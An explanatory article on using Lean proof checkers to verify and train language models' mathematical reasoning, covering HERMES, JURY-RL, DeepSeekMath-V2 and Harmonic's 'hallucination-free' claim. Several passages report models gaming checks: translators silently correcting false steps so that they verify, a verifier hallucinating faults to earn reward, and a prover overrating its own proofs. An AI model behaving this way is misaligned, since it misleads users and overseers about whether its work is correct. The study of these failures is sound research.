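Ospanov and colleagues tested HERMES on MATH-500 and three other benchmarks. AIME'25 contains problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, CollegeMath contains college-level problems, and HARDMath2 contains applied mathematics problems from a graduate class. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model answered once without help, followed by the percentage with HERMES.

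| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8 → 91.2 | 95.8 → 97.2 | 95.8 → 98.4 |
| AIME'25 | 20.0 → 30.0 | 63.3 → 86.7 | 50.0 → 70.0 |
| CollegeMath | 69.1 → 73.0 | 75.2 → 78.9 | 79.8 → 83.3 |
| HARDMath2 | 4.3 → 6.6 | 23.2 → 31.3 | 25.6 → 33.6 |

HERMES improved every score, but AIME'25 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-V3.2's rise from 50% to 70% is a difference of six problems. The researchers repeated the AIME'25 and MATH-500 tests five times, which gives a better estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 49.3% on AIME'25 without help and 74.7% with HERMES, a larger gain than before. o3-mini's average rose from 71.3% to 84.0%, a gain of about four problems instead of the seven in the table.

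The paper reports an average improvement of 23% in its introduction and 14% in its conclusion. Both can be calculated from the scores in the table. Averaging the 12 relative gains gives about 23%, but this method counts Qwen3-8B's rise from 4.3% to 6.6% on HARDMath2 as a 53% improvement. The average score rose 7.8 percentage points, from 57.2% without help to 65.0% with HERMES, which is a relative gain of about 14%.

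The claimed 80% reduction in compute with HERMES is relative to systems that generate five solutions and choose one with a reward model. The researchers estimate that HERMES, including its translator and prover, uses about as much compute as a single unassisted answer. It therefore offers higher accuracy for a similar amount of compute, and the 80% reduction applies only to a developer who would otherwise sample five solutions.

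The test conditions may have favoured HERMES. The prompt and the model's output together were limited to 8,192 tokens per problem. Models that reason at length can use far more than that on a hard competition problem, and the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3.2 without its "thinking" mode. Under a tight limit, an early warning is especially valuable because it stops the model from using its remaining tokens on a mistake. The experiments varied the number of solutions but not the token limit, so they do not show how much HERMES would add if the model could reason for longer.

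With DeepSeek-V3.1, best-of-N selection, which samples several solutions and picks one, scored lower than HERMES even with 60 solutions. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, two of the selection methods overtook HERMES at 20 or more solutions, but they used about 28 times as many tokens. The researchers suggest that a small model's solutions vary more in quality, which gives a selection method more to choose from.

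The study also tested Safe on newer models, with mixed results. On AIME'25, Safe raised o3-mini's average over five runs from 71.3% to 80.0%, while the best ordinary reward model reached 72.0%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, however, Safe scored 46.7%, below the 49.3% for a single answer and the 60.0% for the best reward model. Replacing Safe's translator and prover with the ones from HERMES raised its score to 52.7%, compared with 74.7% for HERMES itself, so better components explain only a small part of HERMES's lead on this benchmark. Both studies had authors from Huawei, so this was not a fully independent test.

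### A weak checker can do harm

HERMES depends heavily on the quality of its parts. With the full system, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 20 problems on AIME'25. It solved 15 when Ospanov and colleagues replaced the prover with Lean's built-in tactics, and 18 when they kept the prover but removed the memory of proved steps.

On MATH-500, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 487 problems with the full system and 465 without the prover. According to the paper's results by topic, it solved 474 with no checker, so it did slightly worse with a checker that lacked the prover than on its own.

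HARDMath2 shows the same pattern for the translator. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 30.3% of the problems with four attempts each at translation and proof, but 15% to 17% with one attempt at translation, however many proof attempts the system made. The results by topic imply that the model solved about 23% on its own.

These comparisons rest on single runs, and the paper does not explain the drop. One possible reason is that a "verification failure" uses up time and tokens and can lead the model to doubt a correct step. A checker that returns few verdicts may make the model's answers worse, so developers have to test the system against the same model working alone.

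### How often the verdicts are right

A model's final score does not show whether the checker's individual verdicts were right. Ospanov and colleagues therefore examined steps from DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions by hand:

| Measure | MATH-500 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Translated steps with an accepted proof ("coverage") | 87% | 76% |
| Translations that human experts judged faithful | 86% | 80% |

The formal check covered only steps that the model chose to submit and the system managed to translate. The percentages for faithful translation are rough, because the experts read only 50 proved and 50 unproved steps per benchmark. Unproved steps made up much less than half of all checked steps, so this sample may not reflect the typical step.

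Geometry was the most common topic among the unproved steps, accounting for 16 of 50 on MATH-500 and 14 of 50 on AIME'25. The researchers link this to Mathlib's limited coverage of geometry, with only about 5,800 definitions and theorems compared with more than 56,000 in algebra.

The audit leaves out how often the checker marks a false step as correct, which is the error that matters most to a user. A translator can be faithful on most steps and still fail on the false ones, which the system exists to catch.

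Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and had a language model change each step slightly to make it false. Eight translators then wrote Lean statements for both versions, and a prover tried to prove or disprove each statement. If Lean accepted a proof for a false step, the translator had almost certainly corrected the error without reporting it. A panel of language models judged 97.8% of the altered steps to be false, and human checks broadly agreed.

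In one case, a correct step derived 45 from the assumption that 3ˣ = 5. A translator called Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number in this step, but declared it a natural number after the researchers changed 45 to 51. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered theorem was vacuously true and could be proved.

All four specialised translators often made false steps provable by correcting the errors in them. Goedel, the family that HERMES uses, was the best of the four at translating correct steps, but it also corrected the most errors on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements that have proofs. Correcting errors is useful for building a collection of theorems, but it hides the mistakes that an error checker is meant to find.

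These results do not give an error rate for HERMES, because Cornish and colleagues tested the translators without HERMES's back-translation step. Back-translation should catch some silent corrections. In the example above, it might produce "x is a natural number". The model that compares the two versions would then have to detect that the original sentence allowed other numbers.

Automatic tests can help when a language model misses such details. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes checks that evaluate a statement with actual numbers and test whether its assumptions contradict each other. In its experiments, these checks found mistakes that every model judge had missed. Zhou and colleagues also tested for contradictory assumptions in 2024. This test would catch the Kimina example if the prover could show that 3ˣ = 5 has no solution in the natural numbers. Numerical checks apply to fewer theorems,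 since many contain no claim that a program can evaluate with numbers.

### Checking after the answer or during it

A check during the reasoning can change the solution. If a check at the third step shows that there are not 152 camels, the model can correct the number before writing anything that depends on it. A system that checks finished solutions can only choose among them or request new ones.

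Checking a finished solution is easier to speed up because the system can check all its steps at the same time. With HERMES, the model has to wait for each verdict before it continues, and DeepSeek-V3.2 called the checker about 5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10 on AIME'25. The estimates of the amount of computation do not include this waiting time, which matters to someone who expects a reply within seconds.

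HERMES and Safe also differ in who selects the steps to check. HERMES instructs the model to submit every critical step, but nothing forces it to. A model that is confident in a false step may never send it to the checker. The model also writes the description that the checker receives, and it may leave out the assumption that makes the step wrong. Safe avoids the problem of unsubmitted steps because it goes through the whole solution, although its translator can still classify a step as needing no check.

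*LogicTrack* (2026) checks every step during the reasoning, so the model does not choose which steps to submit. The model writes one step, a program translates it into formal logic, and a solver tests it before the model goes on. The solver checks whether the step's premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. If they could not, the conclusion follows from the premises and the model may use it in later steps. In the herd example, the two totals allow a number of camels other than 152, so the solver would reject the step.

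However, each step may also include an explanation with background knowledge and unstated assumptions, which the solver accepts as true. Suppose the question had not said how many humps each animal has, and the model added that dromedaries have two. The conclusion could then follow logically from that false premise. Checking steps earlier, or checking every step, does not solve this problem.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. When Ospanov and colleagues sampled five HERMES solutions and used a reward model to choose one, DeepSeek-V3.2's score on AIME'25 rose from 70% to 80%. But this loses most of the compute savings, because the system again has to produce five solutions.

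### Does step checking still help newer models?

The three studies tested these systems with models that are no longer current. Zhou and colleagues used Minerva, Liu and colleagues used models from 2024, and the newest model in the HERMES experiments was DeepSeek-V3.2. None of the studies shows how much a checker would help a leading model of late 2026.

Proof checking can add little on easier mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 479 of the 500 MATH-500 problems on its own and 492 with HERMES. A model that makes even fewer mistakes will benefit less, unless the questions become harder. But harder questions tend to involve concepts missing from Mathlib and steps that are more difficult to translate.

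False alarms also matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the steps a checker refutes. Suppose a checker refutes 70% of false steps and, because of bad translations, 1% of correct ones. If only 10 of a model's 1,000 steps are false, the checker will refute 7 false steps and about 10 correct ones. A model that abandoned every refuted step would abandon more correct steps than false ones.

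But newer models can also improve the checker. In the tests by Cornish and colleagues, general models turned false steps into provable statements less often than specialised translators. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall results. HERMES lets developers replace its translator and prover, so they could combine these models with the much stronger provers of 2026. Such a checker would cost more per call than one built from small specialised models, and its benefit would have to be measured against letting the same model reason for longer on the same budget.

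A checker can also make its objections easier to assess by returning the counterexample along with the verdict. If the counterexample is 124 camels and 56 dromedaries, the model can compare those numbers with the user's question. They give 180 heads and 304 humps, as the question requires, so the objection is sound. If they did not fit the question, that would be good reason to suspect the translation instead of the model's reasoning.

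## Training chat models with a proof checker as judge

Running a checker while a chatbot answers adds computation to every reply. Developers can instead run it during training and reward the model for answers that the checker can prove. Provers already learn from Lean's results this way, and Liu and colleagues have suggested using Safe's scores in training too. A chat model trained this way might make fewer mistakes even when no checker is running.

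### Votes, judges and proofs

When a problem has a known answer, the training program can give a solution 1 point if its final answer matches and 0 if it does not. Someone has to supply those known answers, so researchers have looked for rewards that don't need them.

Majority voting needs the least computation. The model solves each problem several times, and every solution with the most common answer earns a point. This rewards agreement, even when the popular answer is wrong. The usual training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight solutions agree, each of the seven gets about +0.38 and the eighth gets about −2.65. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JURY-RL* that the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit as agreement increases, until the model gives one answer almost every time. It can even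 learn to put the same symbol in every answer box.

A language model can also act as judge, but it makes mistakes too. In one of the team's examples, the problem is to find the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) when x, y and 72 − 3x − 4y are all positive. The correct answer is 1152, at x = 8 and y = 6. The judge assumed x and y were equal and reached the wrong verdict.

Lean is much harder to fool, but it often returns no verdict. If every solution to a problem scores 0 as a result, the model learns nothing from that problem, just as a prover learns nothing when all its attempts fail.

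### How JURY-RL assigns rewards

JURY-RL combines voting with proof. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. A translator from the Goedel family writes up to eight formal statements that combine the question and the candidate. A second language model checks these statements for faithfulness and selects one that passes, and a prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Checking only one candidate per problem reduces the computation needed.

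The reward then depends on whether Lean accepts a proof:

```
Proof found:     1 for solutions with the candidate answer
                 0 for all others

No proof found:  −cα + cα²         for solutions with the candidate answer
                 α(z − z̄) + cα²    for all others
```

Here α is the candidate's share of the eight solutions. For a solution with a different answer, z is the share of the other minority solutions that agree with it, and z̄ is the average of z over the minority. The constant c sets the penalty for an unproved candidate, and the experiments used c = 0.01.

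In the earlier example of the herd of camels and dromedaries, the correct answer is 56 dromedaries. If four solutions give 28, three give 56 and one gives 60, the candidate is 28, which Lean cannot prove when the translation is faithful. The candidate's share α is 1/2. Each solution with 56 agrees with two of the other three minority solutions, so its z is 2/3. The solution with 60 has a z of 0, and the average z̄ is 1/2.

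| Final answer | Solutions | Reward from voting | JURY-RL reward without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 1 | −0.0025 |
| 56 (correct) | 3 | 0 | +0.0858 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | −0.2475 |

The JURY-RL rewards add up to zero, so they shift the model from some answers to others. JURY-RL strengthens the right answer, whereas voting would have strengthened the wrong one.

But the fallback formula doesn't account for which answer is right. If four solutions had given 56 and three had given 28, and the prover had failed, 28 would have earned the positive reward. The effect is strongest when only one solution differs from the rest. After the algorithm's rescaling, the fallback then exactly reverses majority voting, giving that solution +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38.

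### JURY-RL against voting and labels

Chen and colleagues trained three small open models on 7,500 competition problems and tested them on nine benchmarks. Five cover mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC) and two cover programming (LiveCodeBench and CRUX). The others are IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. These are the average scores, in percent:

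| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority voting | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Answers from a larger model | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers (labels) | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL beat voting and the model judge on all three models and roughly matched training on correct answers. However, most of the improvement over the untrained models does not depend on proof, since voting alone produced a large part of it.

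The averages alone don't settle whether JURY-RL works better than training with labels. With Qwen2.5-7B, labelled training averaged 48.4% on the five mathematics benchmarks, against 46.9% for JURY-RL. A separate set of single-attempt scores in the same paper reverses the order, with 46.6% for labelled training and 48.1% for JURY-RL. When the model gets several attempts at each problem, JURY-RL leads consistently, by 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, probably because its fallback reward keeps the model's answers varied.

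The researchers also tested other fallbacks for when Lean found no proof. Giving no reward brought Qwen2.5-7B to 43.2%, so the proof check accounted for most of the improvement on that model. Rewarding the majority answer lowered the average to 34.2%, well below ordinary voting.

Two of the three models are Qwen models, which raises doubt about the size of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) warns that contaminated training data can make reinforcement learning results unreliable, and discusses Qwen models in particular. A model that has already seen a benchmark may appear to learn quickly from almost any reward. Llama 3.2's average rose by about 4 points, compared with 11 and 14 for the Qwen models. This is consistent with contamination but could equally reflect other differences between the models.

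### When the checker rewards a wrong answer

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the Lean check were right, compared with 75.9% of those the model judge accepted. The Lean check was stricter, but nearly one in six of the answers it rewarded was still wrong. It also accepted fewer of the right answers, 88.0% compared with the judge's 96.1%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the false acceptances to translation and to the model that checks the translations, since Lean's logic is sound. They call translation failures conservative because a candidate answer earns no positive reward when its problem has no valid formal statement. That is true when the statement does not compile, but not when it compiles and changes the question. Of the translations that the checking model approved, 87.7% were faithful on MATH-500 and 80% to 82% were faithful on two outside benchmarks. Cornish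 and colleagues found that Goedel translators often correct an error while translating it, which may account for some of the wrong answers that JURY-RL rewarded.

The team also tracked one training run with Qwen2.5-7B. The share of problems on which Lean accepted the candidate rose from 53.0% to 70.7%, and the share on which the candidate was right rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. If 84.5% of accepted candidates were right throughout, the final figures imply that:

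- on about 11% of problems, Lean accepted a wrong candidate;
- on about 8%, the candidate was right but Lean did not prove it;
- on 5.4%, the candidate was wrong and a minority solution was right (the team measured this figure directly).

By the end of training, then, the fallback had more chances to move the model away from a right answer than towards one, although it does nothing when all eight solutions agree. A developer might do better switching it off late in training.

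Missing verdicts did less damage. With one proof attempt instead of 16, the check accepted only about 30% of correct answers, yet the trained model reached a similar final accuracy. A model in training can learn from the problems that do get a verdict, but those verdicts don't help a user whose own question gets none.

The Lean check initially added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, compared with 80 seconds for the judge. The extra time falls during training because the system stores and reuses its verdicts. Once training ends, the model answers at its normal speed.

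Another limit of JURY-RL is that it checks only the final answer, so a solution whose errors cancel out still earns the full reward. Faster checking would not fix this.

### Training with a verifier that reads prose

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, instead used a language model as the verifier. It reads a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, lists the faults and scores the proof. The score is 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

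The verifier was trained on proofs of competition problems that mathematicians had scored, and it earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. When a proof was flawed, however, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score while hallucinating a fault. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether each reported fault exists and justifies the score. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence of improvement.

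The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. Asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, this model tended to call its work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to discourage this. The proof's own score counts for 76% and the accuracy of the model's self-assessment for 24%. If the meta-verifier finds the self-assessment well justified, the rewards are:

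| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that cannot find a proof therefore does better by admitting it than by bluffing. JURY-RL does not create this incentive, because its reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs until one passes all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. With this method, it completely solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition and scored 118 out of 120, according to mathematicians who assessed the proofs for the team. The best human score was 90.

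If the errors in repeated checks were independent, even a verifier that missed a particular flaw 90% of the time would approve the proof in all 64 checks only about 0.1% of the time. But the same model runs every check, so it may miss the same flaw every time.

This happened with NVIDIA's 2026 Olympiad system. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system uses three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model and largely adopts DeepSeek's reward. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one above the gold cutoff. Its internal verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32. The entire overestimate came from the two problems that were hardest for the system, on which it received one point each. The researchers call this a "shared blind spot" in checking by models.

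The NVIDIA team also dropped the reward for honest self-assessment. That reward is evidently not needed for a high score, but a chatbot developer may have more reason to keep it.

### Formal and prose systems at the 2025 Olympiad

At the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model wrote their solutions in prose, and each received full credit on five of the six problems, as Moshkov and colleagues recount. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five. Five full solutions earn 35 points, the gold cutoff that year according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). DeepSeekMath-V2 later solved five of the same problems. Because the systems did not all work under the same conditions, their matching scores do not show that they are equally capable.

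Lean judges proofs more strictly than a human or model grader does. Once a mathematician has confirmed that the six formal statements match the exam, nobody needs to read Seed-Prover's proofs to know that they are valid. With a prose proof, someone has to read every line or trust a model to do so. The 2026 results show why the grader matters. Jurnalul reports that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect scores from the official graders. An investor announced perfect scores for four more systems, but AI agents had graded those.

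Prose systems can handle a wider range of problems because they can start from the question as the organisers wrote it and need no library of formal definitions. Formal systems need the question translated into a formal language, and several have used separate software for geometry. A prose verifier also checks the explanation a user would see, so it can flag a bad argument for a true conclusion.

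Whether formal or prose proofs cost less depends on the task. In Lean, the search for a proof uses the most compute, whereas in prose much of the compute goes to checking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies DeepSeek's procedure to a smaller model, with 128 proofs and 64 checks of each, or 8,192 checks in the first round. NVIDIA's larger system used about 4,800 GPU-hours on the 2026 exam. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Lean, proved all six of that year's problems in h1 for about $8 each. Because the models differ, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the checking method, but it shows that formal proof need not be more expensive.

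The case for formal checking is that, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a learned model's scores and critiques are not equivalent, as evidence, to a proof assistant's check. They add that better results in prose do not by themselves show that a model can write formal proofs.

Shao and colleagues argue that people find faults in proofs without a formal system or a reference solution, and that models can learn to do the same. They also expect progress on natural-language proofs to help formal provers, which often plan a proof informally before writing it in Lean. Researchers have begun to combine formal and informal methods. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, uses Lean to supervise a verifier of natural-language proofs.

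Both kinds of reward are useful for training a chatbot to explain mathematics. Lean's proof check is the better basis for rewarding the final claim when the claim has a faithful translation into Lean, and a prose verifier can judge the explanation. Neither reward gives the model facts it never learned.

### Does mathematical training reduce other errors?

JURY-RL trained only on mathematical problems, so its programming and general tests measure transfer to other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 27.4% to 54.4% on CRUX, a programming test, and from 44.0% to 50.0% on MMLU-Pro, a general one. The CRUX gain came largely from reinforcement learning on mathematics, regardless of the reward used. Rewards based on voting, the model judge, a larger model's answers and labels all raised that score to between 51.9% and 53.7%. The MMLU-Pro gain depended on the reward, as the model judge raised the score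 to 48.7% but the other three left it between 43.7% and 45.1%. Qwen3-1.7B, however, scored lower on MMLU-Pro with JURY-RL (38.1%) than with labels (39.4%).

Other results are harder to attribute to better reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, JURY-RL raised the same model's score from 4.6% to 14.7%, but a version that rewarded a randomly chosen answer whenever the proof failed reached 22.0%. Llama 3.2 became worse at following instructions. Its IFEval score fell from 54.4% to 50.1%, though training with labels caused nearly the same drop.

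None of the nine benchmarks measures how often a model invents facts. MMLU-Pro comes closest because it requires knowledge, but a model could score higher on it while also guessing more confidently on questions it cannot answer.

Studies of other reasoning models point to a risk. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares twelve models on three benchmarks and reports that training on final outcomes tends to increase false or fabricated statements in the reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline to answer, even when questions were unanswerable.

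The most relevant controlled experiment is in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which trained a model by reinforcement learning only on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset that involves no software tools. The model got better at mathematics, but it also hallucinated more on tasks that involve tools, for instance when the tool it needed was unavailable. The paper concludes that rewarding chains of reasoning encourages a model to fill gaps with plausible inventions. However, the experiment did not use proofs as the reward, and errors about tools differ from errors about dates or sources.

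Proof-based training could plausibly have the same side effect. Every problem in a typical mathematics collection has an answer, so even with a checker as strict as Lean, a model loses nothing by always attempting one, just as on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

The type of reward may matter more than the subject. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* also tests a method that rewards the factual accuracy of individual reasoning steps. It both improved mathematical performance and reduced hallucination in Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek's reward for admitting a flawed proof is a similar idea, but the published tests cover only mathematics. A model that learns to recognise gaps in its own proofs may still make confident errors about other facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

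The evidence on transfer is therefore mixed for reasoning and thin for factual accuracy. None of these studies trained a chat model on Lean's verdicts and then measured its false answers to factual questions. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with Lean's verdicts and the other with labelled answers. It would then give both copies and the original model the same factual questions, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

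## What a "verified" label on an answer is worth

A developer who adds a proof checker to a chatbot can mark some of its answers "verified". The kernel guarantees only that a formal statement has a proof, so the value of the label also depends on the chatbot, the translator and the prover.

### The error rate of verified answers

The whole process is a filter. It can endorse an answer because it found a proof, reject it because it found a counter-proof, or leave it unsettled. Four quantities determine how many of the endorsed answers are wrong:

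| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that the chatbot's answer is right | 0.70 |
| f | Chance that the translation is faithful | 0.85 |
| p | Chance that the prover proves a statement that is true and faithful | 0.80 |
| u | Chance that the prover proves an unfaithful statement | 0.30 |

The values are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

If the translator renders a wrong answer faithfully, the formal statement is false, and a sound kernel will not accept a proof of it. A wrong answer can therefore earn the label only if the translation is unfaithful and the resulting statement happens to be provable. The chance of this is (1 − a)(1 − f)u. A right answer can earn the label in the intended way, with a chance of afp, or through an unfaithful but provable translation, with a chance of a(1 − f)u. Dividing the first quantity by the sum of all three gives

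wrong share of verified answers = (1 − a)(1 − f)u / (afp + (1 − f)u)

For 100 answers, the example values give these numbers:

| | 70 right answers | 30 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | 59.5 | 25.5 |
| Faithful translation, proved | 47.6 | 0 |
| Unfaithful translation | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Unfaithful translation, proved | 3.15 | 1.35 |
| Verified in total | 50.75 | 1.35 |

About 52 answers are verified, and about 1.4 of those are wrong. The error rate is 30% for all the answers and 2.6% for the verified ones.

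The other 48 answers get no label, and about 29 of them are wrong. If the chatbot shows them anyway, the user receives the same 30 wrong answers as before, but nearly all of them are now unlabelled. A user who trusts only labelled answers avoids most of the errors but also gives up about 19 right answers.

In about 4.5 of the 52 verified cases, the prover has proved something other than what the chatbot wrote. Most of those answers are right anyway, so a test that only checks final answers against an answer key would miss the bad translations.

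Counter-proofs can settle some of the 48 answers. Suppose the system disproves 80% of the faithful statements of wrong answers and 30% of all unfaithful statements. It would then reject about 25 answers, including 3 that are right, and leave 23 unsettled.

### When the chatbot and the translator make the same mistake

The example assumes, probably too generously, that an unfaithful statement is equally likely to be provable whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers lie between 1 and 10, meaning to include both ends, but the chatbot excludes them and answers 8. If the translator also excludes them, Lean will prove that the answer is 8.

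If u is 0.80 for wrong answers and stays at 0.30 for right ones, 3.6 wrong answers get the label and the error rate of verified answers rises to 6.6%. A shared misreading can also make faithful translations less common among the wrong answers, which raises the error rate further. The table shows this and some other changes to the example.

| Change | Verified answers out of 100 | Share of them that are wrong |
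|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 2.6% |
| u is 0.80 for wrong answers | 54 | 6.6% |
| u is 0.80 and f is 0.60 for wrong answers | 60 | 15.9% |
| Harder questions: a is 0.30 | 25 | 12.7% |
| Weaker prover: p is 0.20 | 16 | 8.2% |
| Better translator: f is 0.99 | 56 | 0.2% |

When Chen and colleagues used Lean to judge answers during training, 15.5% of the accepted answers were wrong, a rate at the upper end of the range.

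A developer can't quote a single error rate for the label, because the rate depends on the questions. Even with the same translator and prover, the label is less reliable on questions the chatbot usually gets wrong, which is where users need it most. Harder questions will usually lower f and p as well.

A weaker prover verifies fewer answers, and a larger share of the answers it verifies are wrong. It fails to prove some right answers but still proves wrong answers that were mistranslated into provable statements. This assumes that it still proves 30% of the unfaithful translations, which is plausible if many of them are as trivial as 0 = 0.

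The risk of an error grows with the number of claims in a reply. If a reply contains five verified claims and each has an independent 2.6% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 12%.

### Harmonic's guarantee

In July 2025 Harmonic released a test version of a phone app based on Aristotle. In its press release, Harmonic called Aristotle the only AI model "built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". Çelebi (2025), in *Harmonic's new AI aims to solve math without errors*, explains that Aristotle writes its solution in Lean, and a non-AI program checks it before the user sees an answer.

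Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, limited the promise to the "quantitative reasoning domains" that Aristotle supports, where he said "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations." At launch this meant mathematical reasoning, and the company planned to add physics, statistics and computer science. In 2024 he had told The New York Times that any answer the system managed to output was "basically guaranteed to be correct".

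Some months after the launch, Achim and his co-founder Vlad Tenev gave a long interview to The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Mathematical Superintelligence*. By then Aristotle also had a web version and an interface for programmers, and its "informal" mode translated ordinary English into Lean. People were uploading whole mathematics papers to have them formalized, and some were checking cryptographic software or designs for an autopilot. Others had asked medical and economic questions, and Harmonic had begun to steer users towards what the system did well.

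When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it pointed to a theorem already in Mathlib. It declined to prove "all is love", saying this was a philosophical statement, and also declined to prove a claim about current events. According to Tenev, the first version would have invented a formal theory for "all is love" and returned a correct proof. The kernel would have correctly accepted that proof, since it followed from the definitions. But Aristotle would have chosen those definitions itself, and Lean does not check whether they match what people mean by love.

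These trials show where Harmonic drew a boundary, but they are too few to give an error rate. The review by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence about translation. In it, human readers confirmed nearly all of a sample of Aristotle's translations. But two model judges had already approved that sample, and the statements came from textbooks, which are worded more carefully than most users' questions.

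Harmonic can defend the phrase "hallucination-free" by pointing out that when Aristotle cannot solve a problem, it typically gives no answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot may invent one. Achim says that Aristotle's informal reasoning component also makes enormous numbers of mistakes, but Lean stops a faulty proof from reaching the user. For a mathematician who writes or checks the formal statement, f is 1, and the formula gives an error rate of exactly zero, setting aside bugs in the kernel. Tenev compares Aristotle to a calculator that the user can talk to, and by that comparison a wrongly entered problem is the user's mistake.

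But a calculator shows the keys that the user pressed. In the informal mode, Aristotle translates the user's question into a formal language that few users can read. If the translation is wrong, the user receives a false answer to a sensible question, with a guarantee attached. That is a hallucination by the usual definition, whichever component caused it. Tenev allowed for this when he said that a Lean proof removes the need for human checking unless there is a bug in the kernel or in "how you've set up the statement". Achim's promise to app users omitted that exception. He specified the subjects covered, but even a purely mathematical question can be mistranslated.

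The guarantee is therefore sound only for people who can check the formal statement, and the app was aimed largely at people who cannot. Harmonic could honestly promise those users that Aristotle had proved the formal statement and that mistranslations were rare, and give the error rate.

### Unchecked prose around a proved claim

Even a correct translation covers only part of what the user reads. In the earlier puzzle about 180 heads and 304 humps, a chatbot could prove that there are 56 dromedaries and then write this reply:

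| Sentence in the reply | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| "There are 56 dromedaries." | True, given the two totals and the number of humps on each kind of animal |
| "Every animal has at least one hump, so the 124 extra humps belong to the 124 camels." | Nothing about this explanation, since Lean may have used a different argument |
| "The puzzle first appeared in a 1931 textbook." | Nothing |

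A single tick at the top of the reply would appear to cover all three sentences. The explanation happens to be sound, but the tick would look the same if the explanation were wrong.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested what happens when a user submits a faulty argument for a true theorem. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were nonnegative. This is wrong: at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the supposed factorisation equals −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof. It found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof based on that. Such a proof can be very short:

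```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : x ≥ -1) : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
  have key : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` confirms the factorisation, and the last line states that a square times a nonnegative number is nonnegative. A student who saw only that the code compiled could conclude that the original argument was right.

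The model revises its code until Lean accepts it, so when the written argument is wrong, the model can only succeed by writing code that doesn't follow that argument.

Bastounis and his co-authors found the same kind of mismatch in a much larger proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. For a term involving pressure, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments.

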